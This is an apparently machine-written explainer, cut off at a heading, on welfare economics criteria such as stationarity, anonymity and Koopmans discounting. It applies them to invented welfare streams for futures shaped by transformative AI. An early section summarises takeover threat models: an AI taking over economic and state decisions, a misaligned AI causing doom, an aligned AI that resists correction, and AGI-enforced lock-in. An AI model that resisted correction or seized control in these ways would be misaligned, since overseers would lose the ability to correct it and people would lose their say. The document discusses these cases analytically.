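# Criteria for ranking long-run welfare across generations, applied to futures shaped by transformative AI

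## Welfare streams and the AI futures to be ranked

Intergenerational welfare economics studies how to compare long histories of well-being in which some generations do better than others. It uses criteria, which are formal rules for ranking any two such histories. The subject goes back at least to 1928, when the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey wrote about how much a nation should save for its descendants. Economists have since applied it mostly to saving, natural resources and climate policy. Decisions about how fast and how carefully to build transformative AI (AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did) also move well-being between people alive now and people born later, so they require the same kind of comparison.

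If a government held AI development back for twenty years of safety research, people alive in those years would forgo the income and medical advances that faster development might have brought them, but their grandchildren would face a smaller chance of catastrophe. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much risk of human extinction a benevolent planner should accept in exchange for faster growth, and how much the planner should pay to eliminate that risk. The answers depend partly on facts about AI and partly on how the planner adds up welfare over time, so two planners who agree on every forecast about AI could still choose opposite policies. A planner who gives every date equal weight will rank any future in which humanity never dies out above any future in which it does, while a planner who discounts later dates may find that some decades of very fast growth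 outweigh an extinction that is certain to follow.

Pivato and Fleurbaey (2024), in *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics*, survey families of candidate criteria based on running totals, averages, the far future or whoever is worst off. Comparing these criteria requires a few shared terms.

### Streams, orders and functions

A **stream** lists the well-being level of each generation in order of time. *Justifying social discounting* (Zuber and Asheim, 2011) writes it as $x = (x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots)$, where the single number $x_t$ measures how well generation $t$ lives. In the stream (10, 10, 4, 10, 10, …), every generation lives at level 10 except the third, which lives at level 4.

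The dots mean that the list has no last entry. Nobody knows when the last generation will live, and an analyst who ends the list at some date gives no weight to anyone who lives after it. But ordinary sums over an endless list may be infinite, which causes much of the difficulty in this subject.

A **social welfare order** is a complete and transitive ranking of streams. It is complete if, for any two streams, one is at least as good as the other, and transitive if x is at least as good as z whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z. Ranking streams by the level of their worst-off generation gives a social welfare order, in which (5, 9, 9, …) and (5, 5, 5, …) tie and both rank below (6, 6, 6, …). The rule "x is better than y when every generation is better off in x" does not give one, because it leaves (3, 7, 7, …) and (6, 6, 6, …) unranked. Economists call a ranking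 with such gaps an incomplete social welfare relation, and some serious proposals are incomplete.

A **social welfare function** W assigns each stream a number so that W(x) ≥ W(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y. For the worst-off rule, W(x) is the lowest level in the stream x, so W(5, 9, 9, …) = 5. Some orders have no such function. For example, a planner could rank streams by the first generation's level, break ties by the second generation's level, then the third's, and so on. This ranking is complete and transitive, but no social welfare function reproduces it if levels can be any real numbers.

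**Utility** is well-being after a transformation u, which sets how much a gain counts at each level. With linear utility, u(x) = x, a rise in well-being from 16 to 25 counts for more than a rise from 4 to 9, because it is 9 units rather than 5. With u(x) = √x, each rise counts for 1, so the smaller gain to the worse-off generation counts as much as the larger gain to the better-off one. The shape of u can decide a ranking by itself, so it needs to be stated each time.

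### Efficiency and equal treatment

Nearly every derivation of a criterion uses two ideas. The first is that a change is an improvement if it benefits someone and harms no one. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (Goodman and Lederman, 2024) states this as **Strong Pareto**: one stream is better than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. So (10, 10, 12, 10, …) is better than (10, 10, 10, 10, …). A safety programme that lowers the first generation's welfare by 2 units and benefits no one, giving (8, 10, 10, …), is worse than no programme. Strong Pareto is a demanding version of the idea because a gain to one generation among infinitely many is enough. Weak Pareto applies only when every generation gains.

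The other idea is that a generation's place in time should not affect how much it counts. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) gives the two standard versions. **Finite anonymity** requires that swapping the welfare levels of finitely many generations leaves a stream equally good. For example, (4, 20, 20, 20, …) and (20, 4, 20, 20, …) are equally good because they differ only in which generation is badly off.

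**Strong anonymity** extends this to any reordering, including one that moves infinitely many generations. For example, one world may alternate between good and bad generations, (20, 4, 20, 4, …), while another has two good generations for every bad one, (20, 20, 4, 20, 20, 4, …). Both contain infinitely many 20s and infinitely many 4s, so some reordering turns one into the other. Strong anonymity therefore implies that they are equally good, though many people would say the second is plainly better.

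Worse, strong anonymity contradicts Strong Pareto. Lowering the first generation's welfare in the alternating world from 20 to 4 gives (4, 4, 20, 4, 20, 4, …). Under Strong Pareto, the new stream is worse, since one generation has lost and none has gained. But it still contains infinitely many generations at each level, so strong anonymity makes it equally good. Goodman and Lederman trace the general problem to the familiar fact that an infinite set can be matched one to one with only part of itself. Finite anonymity avoids this contradiction, because no finite number of swaps can remove a 20.

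In *Intergenerational Equity*, Asheim (2010) describes the field's central dilemma. No explicitly defined ranking can cover all pairs of infinite streams while treating generations equally and being sensitive to the interests of each. One response, which Zuber and Asheim adopt, is to keep strong anonymity and require Strong Pareto only among streams whose levels can be ordered from worst to best. The alternating world can't be ordered this way, because infinitely many 4s would have to come before the first 20.

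### What long-run AI futures look like

Growiec and Prettner map the possibilities most systematically, using a decision tree with four forks. Their definition of transformative AI is narrower than the one above, because it requires machines to do every economically valuable task better than humans.

The first fork is whether transformative AI arrives within some chosen period. If it does not, the future is "more of the same", with at most a moderate rise in growth from narrower AI. If it does, the second fork is whether AI takes over the main decisions in the economy and the state. Where humans keep those decisions, growth speeds up but does not explode, because slow human judgement remains a bottleneck. Such a takeover could happen without violence, through people handing over decisions one after another to stay competitive.

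After a takeover everything depends on the AI's goals. The third fork is whether those goals fit the long-run flourishing of humankind. If they do not, the tree leads to what the two economists call doom. If they do, there is a fourth fork, whether the AI is corrigible, meaning that its goals can adapt when new information shows them to be mistaken, without becoming corrupted as the system improves itself. An aligned and corrigible AI brings "cornucopia", lasting abundance in a fully automated economy. An AI that starts out aligned but resists correction brings doom at a later date. Write $p_1$ to $p_4$ for the probabilities of arrival, takeover, misalignment and non-corrigibility, each conditional on the forks before it. A takeover ends in doom unless the AI is both aligned and corrigible, so the chance of doom is

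$$p_1 p_2\,\bigl[\,1 - (1-p_3)(1-p_4)\,\bigr].$$

With all four probabilities at one half, this comes to 1/4 × 3/4, or about 19%. No expert estimates of the four probabilities existed when Growiec and Prettner wrote, and they present their own values as illustrations. This section uses the tree for the shapes it distinguishes, which do not depend on the probabilities.

The two routes to doom produce different welfare streams. An AI that places no value on human life drives well-being to nothing almost at once. On the other route, failure follows a period of plenty. An AI may pursue too narrow a measure of human consumption and, once technology allows, cut off something vital that the measure omits, such as fresh water. Side effects of fast growth may build up unnoticed. Or the AI may stop working when nobody else can run the machines, leaving people with their own labour and perhaps primitive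 technology. Humanity might survive that last case, but at a much lower level of well-being.

The tree has limits when used to rank welfare streams. Growiec and Prettner leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, so they assign no existential risk from AI to the branches without a takeover. They also group extinction and permanent disempowerment together under doom. That may be reasonable for estimating risk, but a ranking of welfare streams should separate the two, because people would still be alive in a world whose direction they had no say over, and that world may not even be a poor one.

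*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) takes up this middle ground. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because they need people. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so firms must attend to what people will do and buy. As AI replaces human work, that dependence weakens, even without a sudden jump in capability or a plot by AI systems. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for instance, has less reason to keep its citizens content than one funded by taxes on their wages.

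Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, humans keep substantial wealth, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but their influence over the economy shrinks towards zero. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs despite high measured output, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The absolute case gives a welfare stream that rises and then falls. The relative case is harder to represent, because well-being might never drop below today's level, yet Kulveit and colleagues count it as an enormous loss of human potential. A welfare stream can reflect that loss only if lack of control makes people's lives go worse, or if the stream is compared with a better one that humanity could have had.

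The argument for these gradual scenarios rests on incentives, and there is no observed case of a society fully replacing human labour. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This objection has some force, because if progress stalled before full replacement, human labour would keep some of its leverage, and the fall in welfare might be shallower or might not last.

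How long a state of affairs lasts matters when the list of generations has no end. Through most of history, good and bad periods have both ended. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) gives reasons why AI could change that. A dominant power could train an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly human or greater ability across cognitive tasks) to understand and enforce a constitution, and give it control over police and military machines. It could store copies of the AGI in several places to guard against loss, and periodically reload the original to check that the working versions had not drifted. Death and generational turnover, which have weakened every earlier regime's control, would no longer do so. The essay adopts a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of the world becomes locked in when uncertainty about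 its long-run outcome falls sharply. Lock-in in this sense can be good or bad, since the same machinery could preserve a good constitution or a cruel one. It is therefore a reason to take permanent plateaus seriously at both high and low levels of welfare. The essay treats lock-in events as fairly likely this century, but not certain.

### Five example streams

Five simple streams represent these futures. Their numbers are invented, and were chosen to make the criteria disagree where the literature suggests they might.

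| Stream | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 | Every later generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Early sacrifice | 8 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Hard transition | 10 | 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Boom then decline | 20 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Early extinction | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Steady* is a world that AI never transforms, with ordinary growth left out to keep welfare flat. In *early sacrifice*, the first generation gives something up, through delay or spending on safety, and every later generation enjoys abundance. *Hard transition* reaches the same abundance, but only after the second generation suffers a loss. Growiec and Prettner mention a milder case, the "J-curve", in which productivity stagnates or falls while firms reorganise around a new technology. A drop from 10 to 4 is much harsher, and closer to what might follow if wages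 collapsed before anyone had arranged another source of income. *Boom then decline* corresponds to absolute disempowerment, or to an AI that fails and leaves people poor. *Early extinction* is the delayed form of doom, in which humanity dies out after two generations of very high welfare.

The abundant streams level off at 20, but the economy in the cornucopia scenario keeps growing. At 30% a year, compounded continuously, consumption multiplies by about 1,800 in a 25-year generation. At 1.75%, the rate Growiec and Prettner assume without a takeover, it multiplies by about 1.5. If each further gain in consumption adds less to well-being, well-being can approach a ceiling however rich people become, and a plateau is then a fair simplification. Someone who thinks well-being has no ceiling will find 20 far too low.

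The table rests on several other assumptions. Each generation gets one number, which hides inequality within that generation. A 20 could be the average of a few people in luxury and many in poverty. Welfare levels are on a common scale, so 20 means the same quality of life for the first generation as for the hundredth. Every generation has the same number of people, which for now excludes futures with vast populations of digital minds. Utility is linear unless stated otherwise. Each stream is treated as certain, though a real decision about AI is a gamble over many streams.

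Zero stands for a neutral life, neither good nor bad for the person who lives it, so a level of 4 is a poor life but still one worth having. Writing extinction as a run of zeros is a questionable choice, because a generation that never exists is not a generation of people with neutral lives. This problem comes up again once population size is allowed to vary. The zeros in the table also record only human welfare, and human extinction might not leave Earth without a civilisation. Forethought puts the chance above one half that another species would eventually build one if humans died out and most other mammals survived. An AI that had displaced humanity would probably go on building a civilisation of its own.

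Strong Pareto ranks none of the ten pairs of these five streams. The first two generations do better in early extinction than in any other stream, and generations from the third on do worse. Compared with the remaining three streams, boom then decline is better for the first generation and worse from the fourth on. Only the first generation does better in steady than in early sacrifice, and only the second does better in steady than in hard transition. The first generation does better in hard transition (10) than in early sacrifice (8), but the second does better in early sacrifice (20) than in hard transition (4).

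## What stationarity, separability and independence require

Any criterion that ranks the five example streams needs conditions beyond Strong Pareto. *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (Koopmans 1960) proposed the most influential ones and derived from them a preference for earlier over later satisfactions. Each condition ties the ranking of one pair of streams to the ranking of another, but doesn't rank any pair by itself. A planner who accepts the conditions and has settled one choice has therefore settled many others, including some she may never have considered.

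### Dropping a shared first generation

Write $(a, x)$ for the stream that starts with a generation at level $a$ and continues with the stream $x$, and write $\succsim$ for "is at least as good as". **Separable future** requires that, for all levels $a$ and $b$,

$$(a,x) \succsim (a,y) \iff (b,x) \succsim (b,y).$$

If the first generation does equally well under two options, its level does not affect how the options rank for later generations. Steady (10, 10, 10, …) and hard transition (10, 4, 20, 20, …) both start at 10, so a planner who prefers steady must also prefer (20, 10, 10, …) to (20, 4, 20, 20, …). This rules out the intelligible view that a level of 10 is acceptable for people whose parents had 10 but a lasting loss for people whose parents had 20, so that returning to 20 would justify one generation at 4.

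Koopmans' own stationarity postulate is about timing. It requires that for some level $a$,

$$(a,x) \succsim (a,y) \iff x \succsim y.$$

Putting that one generation in front of both streams delays everything in them by a generation and leaves their ranking unchanged. If separable future also holds, the ranking stays unchanged whatever the shared generation's welfare level. Together, the two conditions imply that if two streams share their first generation, dropping it and moving the rest one generation earlier leaves their ranking unchanged. Some economists call this combination **independent future**, while much of the recent literature, including Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra (2020), *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity*, calls it **stationarity**.

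Steady and hard transition both give the first generation 10. Dropping that generation leaves (10, 10, …) and (4, 20, 20, …), which a stationary ranking must order the same way as the original pair. So a planner can't accept a hard transition when the next generation would bear the fall to 4 but reject it when her own generation would. She also can't accept the fall for her own generation but reject it for the next because they haven't agreed to it.

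Some simple criteria fail the condition, such as ranking streams by their worst-off generation. This rule makes (4, 10, 10, …) and (4, 20, 20, …) equally good, because the lowest level in both is 4, but it ranks (20, 20, …) above (10, 10, …) when the shared 4 is removed.

### Ignoring generations with nothing at stake

**Separable present** applies the same idea to the other end of the stream. It requires that a trade-off between the first two generations come out the same way whatever level the later generations share:

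$$(a,b,z) \succsim (c,d,z) \iff (a,b,z') \succsim (c,d,z').$$

Suppose a government could spread the loss in the hard transition more evenly, giving (6, 6, 20, 20, …) instead of (10, 4, 20, 20, …). If a planner ranks the even split higher, she must also rank (6, 6, 4, 4, …) above (10, 4, 4, 4, …). Full **separability** extends this to any set of generations. If two streams give a generation the same level, changing it to the same new level in both does not change their ranking.

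Separability is useful in practice because planners know little about the far future. Early sacrifice (8, 20, 20, …) and hard transition (10, 4, 20, 20, …) are identical from the third generation on. Under separability, the choice between them depends only on whether 2 units for generation 1 outweigh 16 units for generation 2, and the planner need not know whether later generations will live in abundance, in poverty or not at all. It also seems morally odd for a decision to depend on people it doesn't affect. The practical advantage is limited, though, because most large decisions about AI do affect later generations. The steady and early-sacrifice streams, for example, differ at every date.

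Zuber and Asheim question separability with two comparisons. One might judge (1, 4, 5, 5, …) better than (2, 2, 5, 5, …), since generation 1 gives up one unit and generation 2 gains two. The separable present condition then requires that (1, 4, 2, 2, …) be better than (2, 2, 2, 2, …), because only the shared level of the later generations has changed. But when later generations live at 5, the gain goes to a generation that remains poorer than all its descendants, whereas when they live at 2, the same trade makes generation 2 the richest of all and generation 1 the poorest. A planner who accepts the trade in the first case may well reject it in the second.

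If the planner adds up utilities weighted by date, no utility function is consistent with both judgements. The later generations cancel out of each comparison, leaving the same question about generations 1 and 2.

A defender of separability can reply that generation 1 loses exactly as much in both settings and generation 2 gains exactly as much. On this view, if anyone's life went worse because of where they stood relative to their descendants, their welfare level should already include that. The disagreement is about whether relative position can matter to the value of a stream without mattering to anyone who lives in it. Zuber and Asheim claim only that the two conflicts need not be resolved the same way, but this is enough to show that separability is a substantive moral view rather than an accounting convention.

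They keep **restricted** versions of separable present, separable future and stationarity, which apply only when no stream in the comparison ever falls from one generation to the next. The stream (1, 4, 2, 2, …) falls, so a planner who accepts only the restricted conditions may treat the two comparisons differently. In streams that never fall, the order of generations in time is also their order from worst-off to best-off, and changing a shared level can't alter who is poorer than whom. Decision theorists restrict the sure-thing principle in much the same way. Under their comonotonic version, a person should ignore an outcome that two gambles share, but this applies only if both gambles rank the possible states of the world in the same order, from worse to better.

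Restricted stationarity has a similar limit. It applies only when the shared generation added in front of two streams is no better off than the generation that follows it. Adding a 6 in front of steady and early sacrifice gives (6, 10, 10, …) and (6, 8, 20, 20, …), and the restricted conditions together require the original ranking to stay the same. Adding a 15 instead makes both streams fall after the first generation, so the ranking may change. Of the five example streams, only steady and early sacrifice never fall, so the restricted conditions apply directly only to that pair. Zuber and Asheim acknowledge that their weaker form of stationarity can leave a society unable to stick to its plans.

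### Adding the same amounts to both streams

**Additive independence** requires that if $x \succsim y$, then $x + w \succsim y + w$ for any stream of well-being $w$, with levels added generation by generation.

Additive independence resembles separability but requires more in one respect. Suppose generation 2 gets 6 more units in both steady and hard transition. Steady becomes (10, 16, 10, 10, …) and hard transition becomes (10, 10, 20, 20, …). Generation 2 still loses 6 units in the transition, but it now falls to 10 instead of 4. Under additive independence, a planner who rejected the original transition because it left generation 2 poor must also reject the milder one. Separability allows her to accept the milder one, because it applies only to generations with the same level in both streams, and generation 2 has different levels.

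Nakamura (2026), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, calls the condition full additivity and uses two weaker forms to derive a criterion based on long-run averages. One-generation additivity permits the change only in a single generation's level. Periodic additivity covers only streams that repeat a finite block for ever, such as the alternating world (20, 4, 20, 4, …). With finitely many generations, a planner could build up any added stream by changing one generation at a time, so one-generation additivity would amount to full additivity. With infinitely many generations, she would never finish, so the two conditions are not equivalent.

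Combined with finite anonymity, even the one-generation form rules out preferring a more equal split of the same total between two generations. Nakamura proves that if two streams differ only in two generations, and those two generations have the same total in each stream, the streams are equally good. For example, adding 3 to generation 2 in both hard transition (10, 4, 20, 20, …) and the even split (7, 7, 20, 20, …) gives (10, 7, 20, 20, …) and (7, 10, 20, 20, …). These differ only by a swap, so finite anonymity makes them equally good, and taking the 3 away leaves hard transition and the even split equally good.

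How objectionable that is depends on whether the planner adds up levels of well-being or utilities. If the planner adds up well-being, the condition makes a unit count the same for a poor generation as for a rich one. With utilities, the shape of u can give priority to the poor. For example, if u(x) = √x, the two generations' utilities total about 5.29 under the even split and 5.16 under the unequal one, and Strong Pareto then makes the even split better.

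Nakamura describes two interpretations of additivity. On the more common one, additivity reflects a limit on what a planner can compare. A planner who can compare gains and losses between generations, but not their absolute levels, must use a ranking that stays the same when the zero point on any generation's scale shifts, which adds the same amount to that generation in every stream. On the other interpretation, the planner can compare levels, and additivity is a condition on combining judgements. If x is at least as good as y, and w is as good as itself, then x and w together should be at least as good as y and w together. The milder transition above is a reason to doubt this, because with generation 2's extra 6 units, the fall ends well above poverty instead of in it.

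### Plans that each generation can revisit

Generation 1 may adopt a plan for AI, but generation 2 will have its own government and may drop the plan. Write $\succsim_1$ for the ranking that generation 1 uses and $\succsim_2$ for the one that generation 2 uses. Suppose the first generation lives at level $a$ in any case, and afterwards either $x$ or $y$ follows. There are three judgements to compare:

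- A: $(a,x) \succsim_1 (a,y)$. Generation 1 favours $x$ as the future of its descendants.
- B: $x \succsim_1 y$. Generation 1 would favour $x$ if it began at once.
- C: $x \succsim_2 y$. Generation 2 favours $x$ when its turn comes.

Stationarity requires A and B always to agree. **Time invariance** requires B and C to agree, so that successive generations rank the streams ahead of them the same way. **Time consistency** requires A and C to agree, so that generation 2 wants to carry out what generation 1 planned. Any two of these conditions imply the third, because two judgements that each agree with another one agree with each other. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, proved this for dated payments and noted that no single condition implies another. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, extend the result to whole streams.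 They also quote a 1964 warning by Koopmans and two co-authors that stationarity concerns only the ranking that guides present decisions, and implies nothing about the ranking people will hold a period later.

Halevy tested how often people meet some of these conditions but not others. Students at the University of British Columbia chose between $100 at once and a slightly different sum a week later, and also between $100 in four weeks and a similar range of sums in five. Four weeks later, when the earlier payment in the second choice had become immediate, the experimenters offered that choice again. A student with stationary preferences demands the same extra money for waiting in both of the original choices. A time-consistent student answers the second choice the same way both times. More than half of the students were time-consistent, but only three-quarters of those had stationary preferences,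 as did about half of the inconsistent students. The results show that people often change their plans for reasons other than a bias towards the present, though choices over small sums and short delays are no guide to what a society ought to do about AI.

The following example has a society that keeps the same ranking over time, but not a stationary one. Each generation gives itself weight 1, the next generation 1/4, the one after that 1/8, then 1/16 and so on, and adds up the weighted levels. Compared with steady, hard transition costs generation 2 six units and gives every later generation ten. Generation 1 values the difference at

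$$-6 \times \tfrac14 + 10\left(\tfrac18 + \tfrac1{16} + \cdots\right) = -1.5 + 2.5 = 1,$$

and plans the transition. Generation 2 applies the same weights, counting from itself, and gets

$$-6 + 10\left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \cdots\right) = -6 + 5 = -1,$$

so it cancels the transition if it still can. Now suppose that preparing for the transition costs generation 1 half a unit. Generation 1 still judges the plan worthwhile, generation 2 still cancels it, and the result is (9.5, 10, 10, …). That stream is worse than steady by Strong Pareto, although both generations followed the society's ranking faithfully.

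With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the ranking is stationary, and both generations want the transition. A society could also avoid the reversal by giving up time invariance. Generation 2 would then keep the weights that generation 1 started with, counting generation 3 half as much as itself, and would go ahead with the transition. But those weights depend on a fixed starting date, and one can fairly ask why people born later should defer to it.

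Millner and Heal describe a case where judging from a fixed date seems right. Ada and Bertha, twins aged sixty, inherit a cousin's fortune, and a planner divides it equally. Ten years later Ada has spent most of her share and Bertha has saved most of hers. A planner with time-invariant preferences ignores the twins' past spending and divides what remains equally again, at Bertha's expense. Most people would find that unfair. But the case depends on the same two people being present throughout. When a nation decides generation by generation how much oil to extract, Millner and Heal think it more realistic to expect each new group of citizens to apply its own judgement in the same way as the last. They offer this as a prediction about behaviour, without claiming that it is right. A national plan for AI looks much more like the oil decision than the inheritance, so a society that ranks AI futures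 by a non-stationary criterion should expect its successors to reopen the plan.

Disagreement among citizens can create the problem even if every citizen has a stationary ranking. Suppose society gives equal weight to a patient view, which multiplies the value of well-being by a discount factor of 0.9 for each later generation, and an impatient view, which uses 0.5. Millner and Heal show that the combined ranking is time-consistent only if each view's influence shrinks in line with its own discount factor. After five generations, the patient view would carry about 95% of the weight, whatever the people then alive believed. Keeping the two views at equal weight preserves time invariance, but later generations will then want to change the plan.

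A generation that expects its successors to revise the plan can adjust its own choices. In the example above, generation 1 would foresee the cancellation and avoid giving up the half unit. Long-run planning then becomes a game between generations, as Asheim and colleagues point out, and a generation may be unable to rely on the next one to follow the best plan. Generation 1 could instead try to bind its successors, perhaps with the kind of AI-enforced constitution that Forethought describes. This would protect the plan from reversal, but the case for it would be only as strong as the case for letting generation 1 impose its ranking on everyone else.

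### Whether stationarity is worth keeping

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that time consistency has some intuitive appeal but stationarity has none. If he is right, stationarity matters only as a means to time consistency, and only for people who also accept time invariance. Asheim, d'Aspremont and Banerjee (2010), in *Generalized time-invariant overtaking*, defend stationarity on that ground. They also show a drawback of stationarity, with an example that carries over to the alternating worlds (4, 20, 4, 20, …) and (20, 4, 20, 4, …). Suppose that swapping the first generation with the second, the third with the fourth and so on leaves a stream equally good. This is a case of *fixed-step anonymity*, which allows reorderings within blocks of a fixed length. The two worlds are then equally good, since the swap turns each into the other.

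Adding a generation at level 4 to the front of both streams gives (4, 4, 20, 4, 20, …) and (4, 20, 4, 20, 4, …). Swapping neighbours in the second stream turns it into (20, 4, 20, 4, 20, …), which equal treatment counts as equally good. But Strong Pareto ranks this swapped stream above (4, 4, 20, 4, 20, …), because generation 1 is better off and everyone else is at the same level. The second stream must then be better than the first, whereas stationarity requires the two to stay equally good. A planner who wants Strong Pareto and stationarity must therefore give up this form of equal treatment. The 2010 paper keeps stationarity and leaves the two alternating worlds unranked.

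Stationarity can conflict even with finite anonymity. The intuition, according to Asheim and colleagues, is that if the present generation has some weight and stationarity gives each later generation the same weight relative to its own successors, less and less weight remains for the rest of the stream. The conflict arises when the ranking is also complete and meets some mild requirements, so stationarity alone does not require discounting.

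### Transformative AI as a one-off event

Stationarity constrains how a planner ranks streams, whether or not anyone can bring them about. It doesn't limit how the set of feasible streams changes over time, so it can apply even if transformative AI arrives only once. No government in 1950 could have chosen (4, 20, 20, …), because no technology available then could produce it. If a government in 2040 could choose this stream and did, it might be using the same ranking that the 1950 government would have used.

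The ranking would change if, for instance, a planner gave double weight to the generation alive when AI arrives because so much depends on it. Suppose that AI arrives in generation 2 and that the weights otherwise halve with each generation. Hard transition then scores 1 point below steady, but (4, 20, 20, …) scores 9 points above (10, 10, …). Dropping the shared first generation therefore reverses the ranking, which violates stationarity. But the argument for the double weight is poor. If people lose their livelihoods or their say over their own lives when AI arrives, their level of well-being should already reflect that. If they have unusual influence over the future, they have reason to act carefully, but their own welfare does not count for more.

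Extinction risk is a better reason to treat the date AI arrives as special. Suppose that AI arrives between generations 1 and 2 with a one-half chance of extinction, that the choice of plan does not affect this risk, and that extinction counts as zero. A planner who halves the weight with each generation and multiplies it by the chance that people will exist gets weights of 1, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. These are the same weights that led generation 2 to cancel the transition, but this time the transition goes ahead. If generation 2 exists, the danger has passed, so its weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and hard transition beats steady by 4 points. Halevy suggests something similar for individuals, who may have non-stationary but time-consistent preferences because the present is certain and the future is not. In the AI case, the planner can keep a stationary ranking by listing extinction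 as one of the possible streams, with its own probability, instead of building the risk into the weights.

The twins' example gives only weak support for treating the arrival of AI as a fixed starting date, like the day of their inheritance. Ada had already enjoyed her share when the planner came back, whereas people born after AI arrives will have had no share to spend.

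## How these conditions lead to discounting, and what discounting prefers

A planner who accepts stationarity, the separable present condition and some technical conditions must rank streams by a sum of utilities in which each generation's weight is a fixed fraction of the previous generation's. Economists call this criterion **discounted utilitarianism**. Koopmans proved the result first, and *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) gives a simpler proof that also closes some gaps in his.

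### From the conditions to a discounted sum

The proof starts with streams that become constant after some date, as all five example streams do. Under separable present, the trade-off between generations 1 and 2 does not depend on later generations. Adding the same first generation to each stream shifts that trade-off to generations 2 and 3, and stationarity keeps the ranking the same. So the trade-off between generations 2 and 3 doesn't depend on any other generation either, and repeating the step shows the same for every later adjacent pair. Because these pairs overlap, a theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman extends the independence to every set of generations. With stationarity, separable present therefore implies full separability.

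A continuous ranking that is separable in this way has an additive form. There is a function $V_t$ for each generation such that the planner ranks streams by

$$V_1(x_1) + V_2(x_2) + \cdots + V_T(x_T) + R_T(a),$$

where $a$ is the constant level after generation $T$ and $R_T$ gives the value of that constant tail. At this stage the functions could differ in any way. $V_2$ might penalise poverty heavily while $V_3$ hardly registers it.

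Stationarity removes that freedom. Moving every level one place later leaves the ranking unchanged, so $V_2(x_1) + V_3(x_2) + \cdots$ must order streams exactly as $V_1(x_1) + V_2(x_2) + \cdots$ does. Two sums of this kind give the same order only if one is a positive multiple of the other, apart from added constants. Hence $V_2 = \beta V_1$, $V_3 = \beta V_2$ and so on, with the same $\beta$ throughout. Writing $u$ for $V_1$ gives

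$$u(x_1) + \beta u(x_2) + \beta^2 u(x_3) + \cdots$$

The conditions so far allow $\beta$ to be 1 or more. Suppose it is 1, utility is linear, and generation 1's welfare in the steady stream falls from 10 to 9. An extra 0.1 for each of the next ten generations makes up for the loss. So does an extra 0.001 for each of the next thousand, or a millionth for each of the next million. As the gains get smaller, these streams approach (9, 10, 10, …), because the largest difference at any date shrinks to zero. Continuity, in the strong form that Koopmans used, requires this limit to be at least as good as the steady stream if every stream approaching it is. The loss to generation 1 would then not make the stream worse, which contradicts sensitivity to the present. A $\beta$ above 1 fails in the same way, since it gives the later gains even more weight.

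Bleichrodt and colleagues use a weaker condition called **tail robustness**. If a stream is better than some constant stream, it must remain better after the constant replaces its tail, provided the replacement starts late enough. They show that without this condition $\beta$ could be above 1, and a person could then prefer cake to bread for any finite number of days and yet prefer bread for ever to cake for ever.

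Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden (2009), in *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*, point out that Koopmans needs separable present only for the last step. Without it, the value of a stream still depends on the first generation's utility and the value of everything after it, but the two need not combine as a weighted sum. The weight on the present could fall, for instance, when the future is poorer. Asheim and his co-authors find separable present the hardest condition to defend ethically, which fits the doubts that the comparison between (1, 4, 5, 5, …) and (1, 4, 2, 2, …) raises about it.

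The theorem also leaves the size of $\beta$ open. Both 0.5 and 0.999999 satisfy every condition, so a planner can't cite Koopmans in support of any particular discount rate.

### Scores for the five streams

Multiplying the sum by $1-\beta$ makes the weights add up to 1:

$$W(x) = (1-\beta)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \beta^{t-1} u(x_t).$$

With linear utility, a constant stream's score then equals its level, so steady scores 10 for every $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$, hard transition scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 20 = 11. The table gives the other scores from the same formula, along with the yearly discount rate equivalent to each $\beta$ if a generation lasts 30 years.

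| Stream | β = 0.5 (2.3% a year) | β = 0.9 (0.35% a year) | β = 0.99 (0.03% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Early sacrifice | 14 | 18.8 | 19.9 |
| Hard transition | 11 | 17.6 | 19.7 |
| Boom then decline | 18 | 8.3 | 4.5 |
| Early extinction | 22.5 | 5.7 | 0.6 |

At $\beta = 0.5$ the first two generations carry three-quarters of the total weight, and early extinction gives both of them 30. At $\beta = 0.9$ those two generations carry only 19%, and early extinction drops from first place to last. As $\beta$ approaches 1, each stream's score approaches the level the stream settles at.

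The rankings switch at fairly low discount rates. Boom then decline gives the first three generations, whose combined weight is $1-\beta^3$, a level of 20 and the rest a level of 4, so it scores $20 - 16\beta^3$. This equals steady's 10 when $\beta^3 = 0.625$, or $\beta \approx 0.855$, which is a rate of about 0.52% a year. A planner with a lower rate prefers steady. Early extinction scores $30(1-\beta^2)$ and falls below early sacrifice once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.68, which is a rate of about 1.3% a year. At any higher rate, a planner prefers early extinction, where the world dies out after sixty years, to early sacrifice, where every generation but the first lives in abundance.

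Giving priority to the badly off through the shape of $u$ barely changes this. With $u(x) = \sqrt{x}$ and $\beta = 0.5$, boom then decline moves slightly ahead of early extinction (4.16 to 4.11), but both remain well above early sacrifice (3.65).

### Dictatorship of the present

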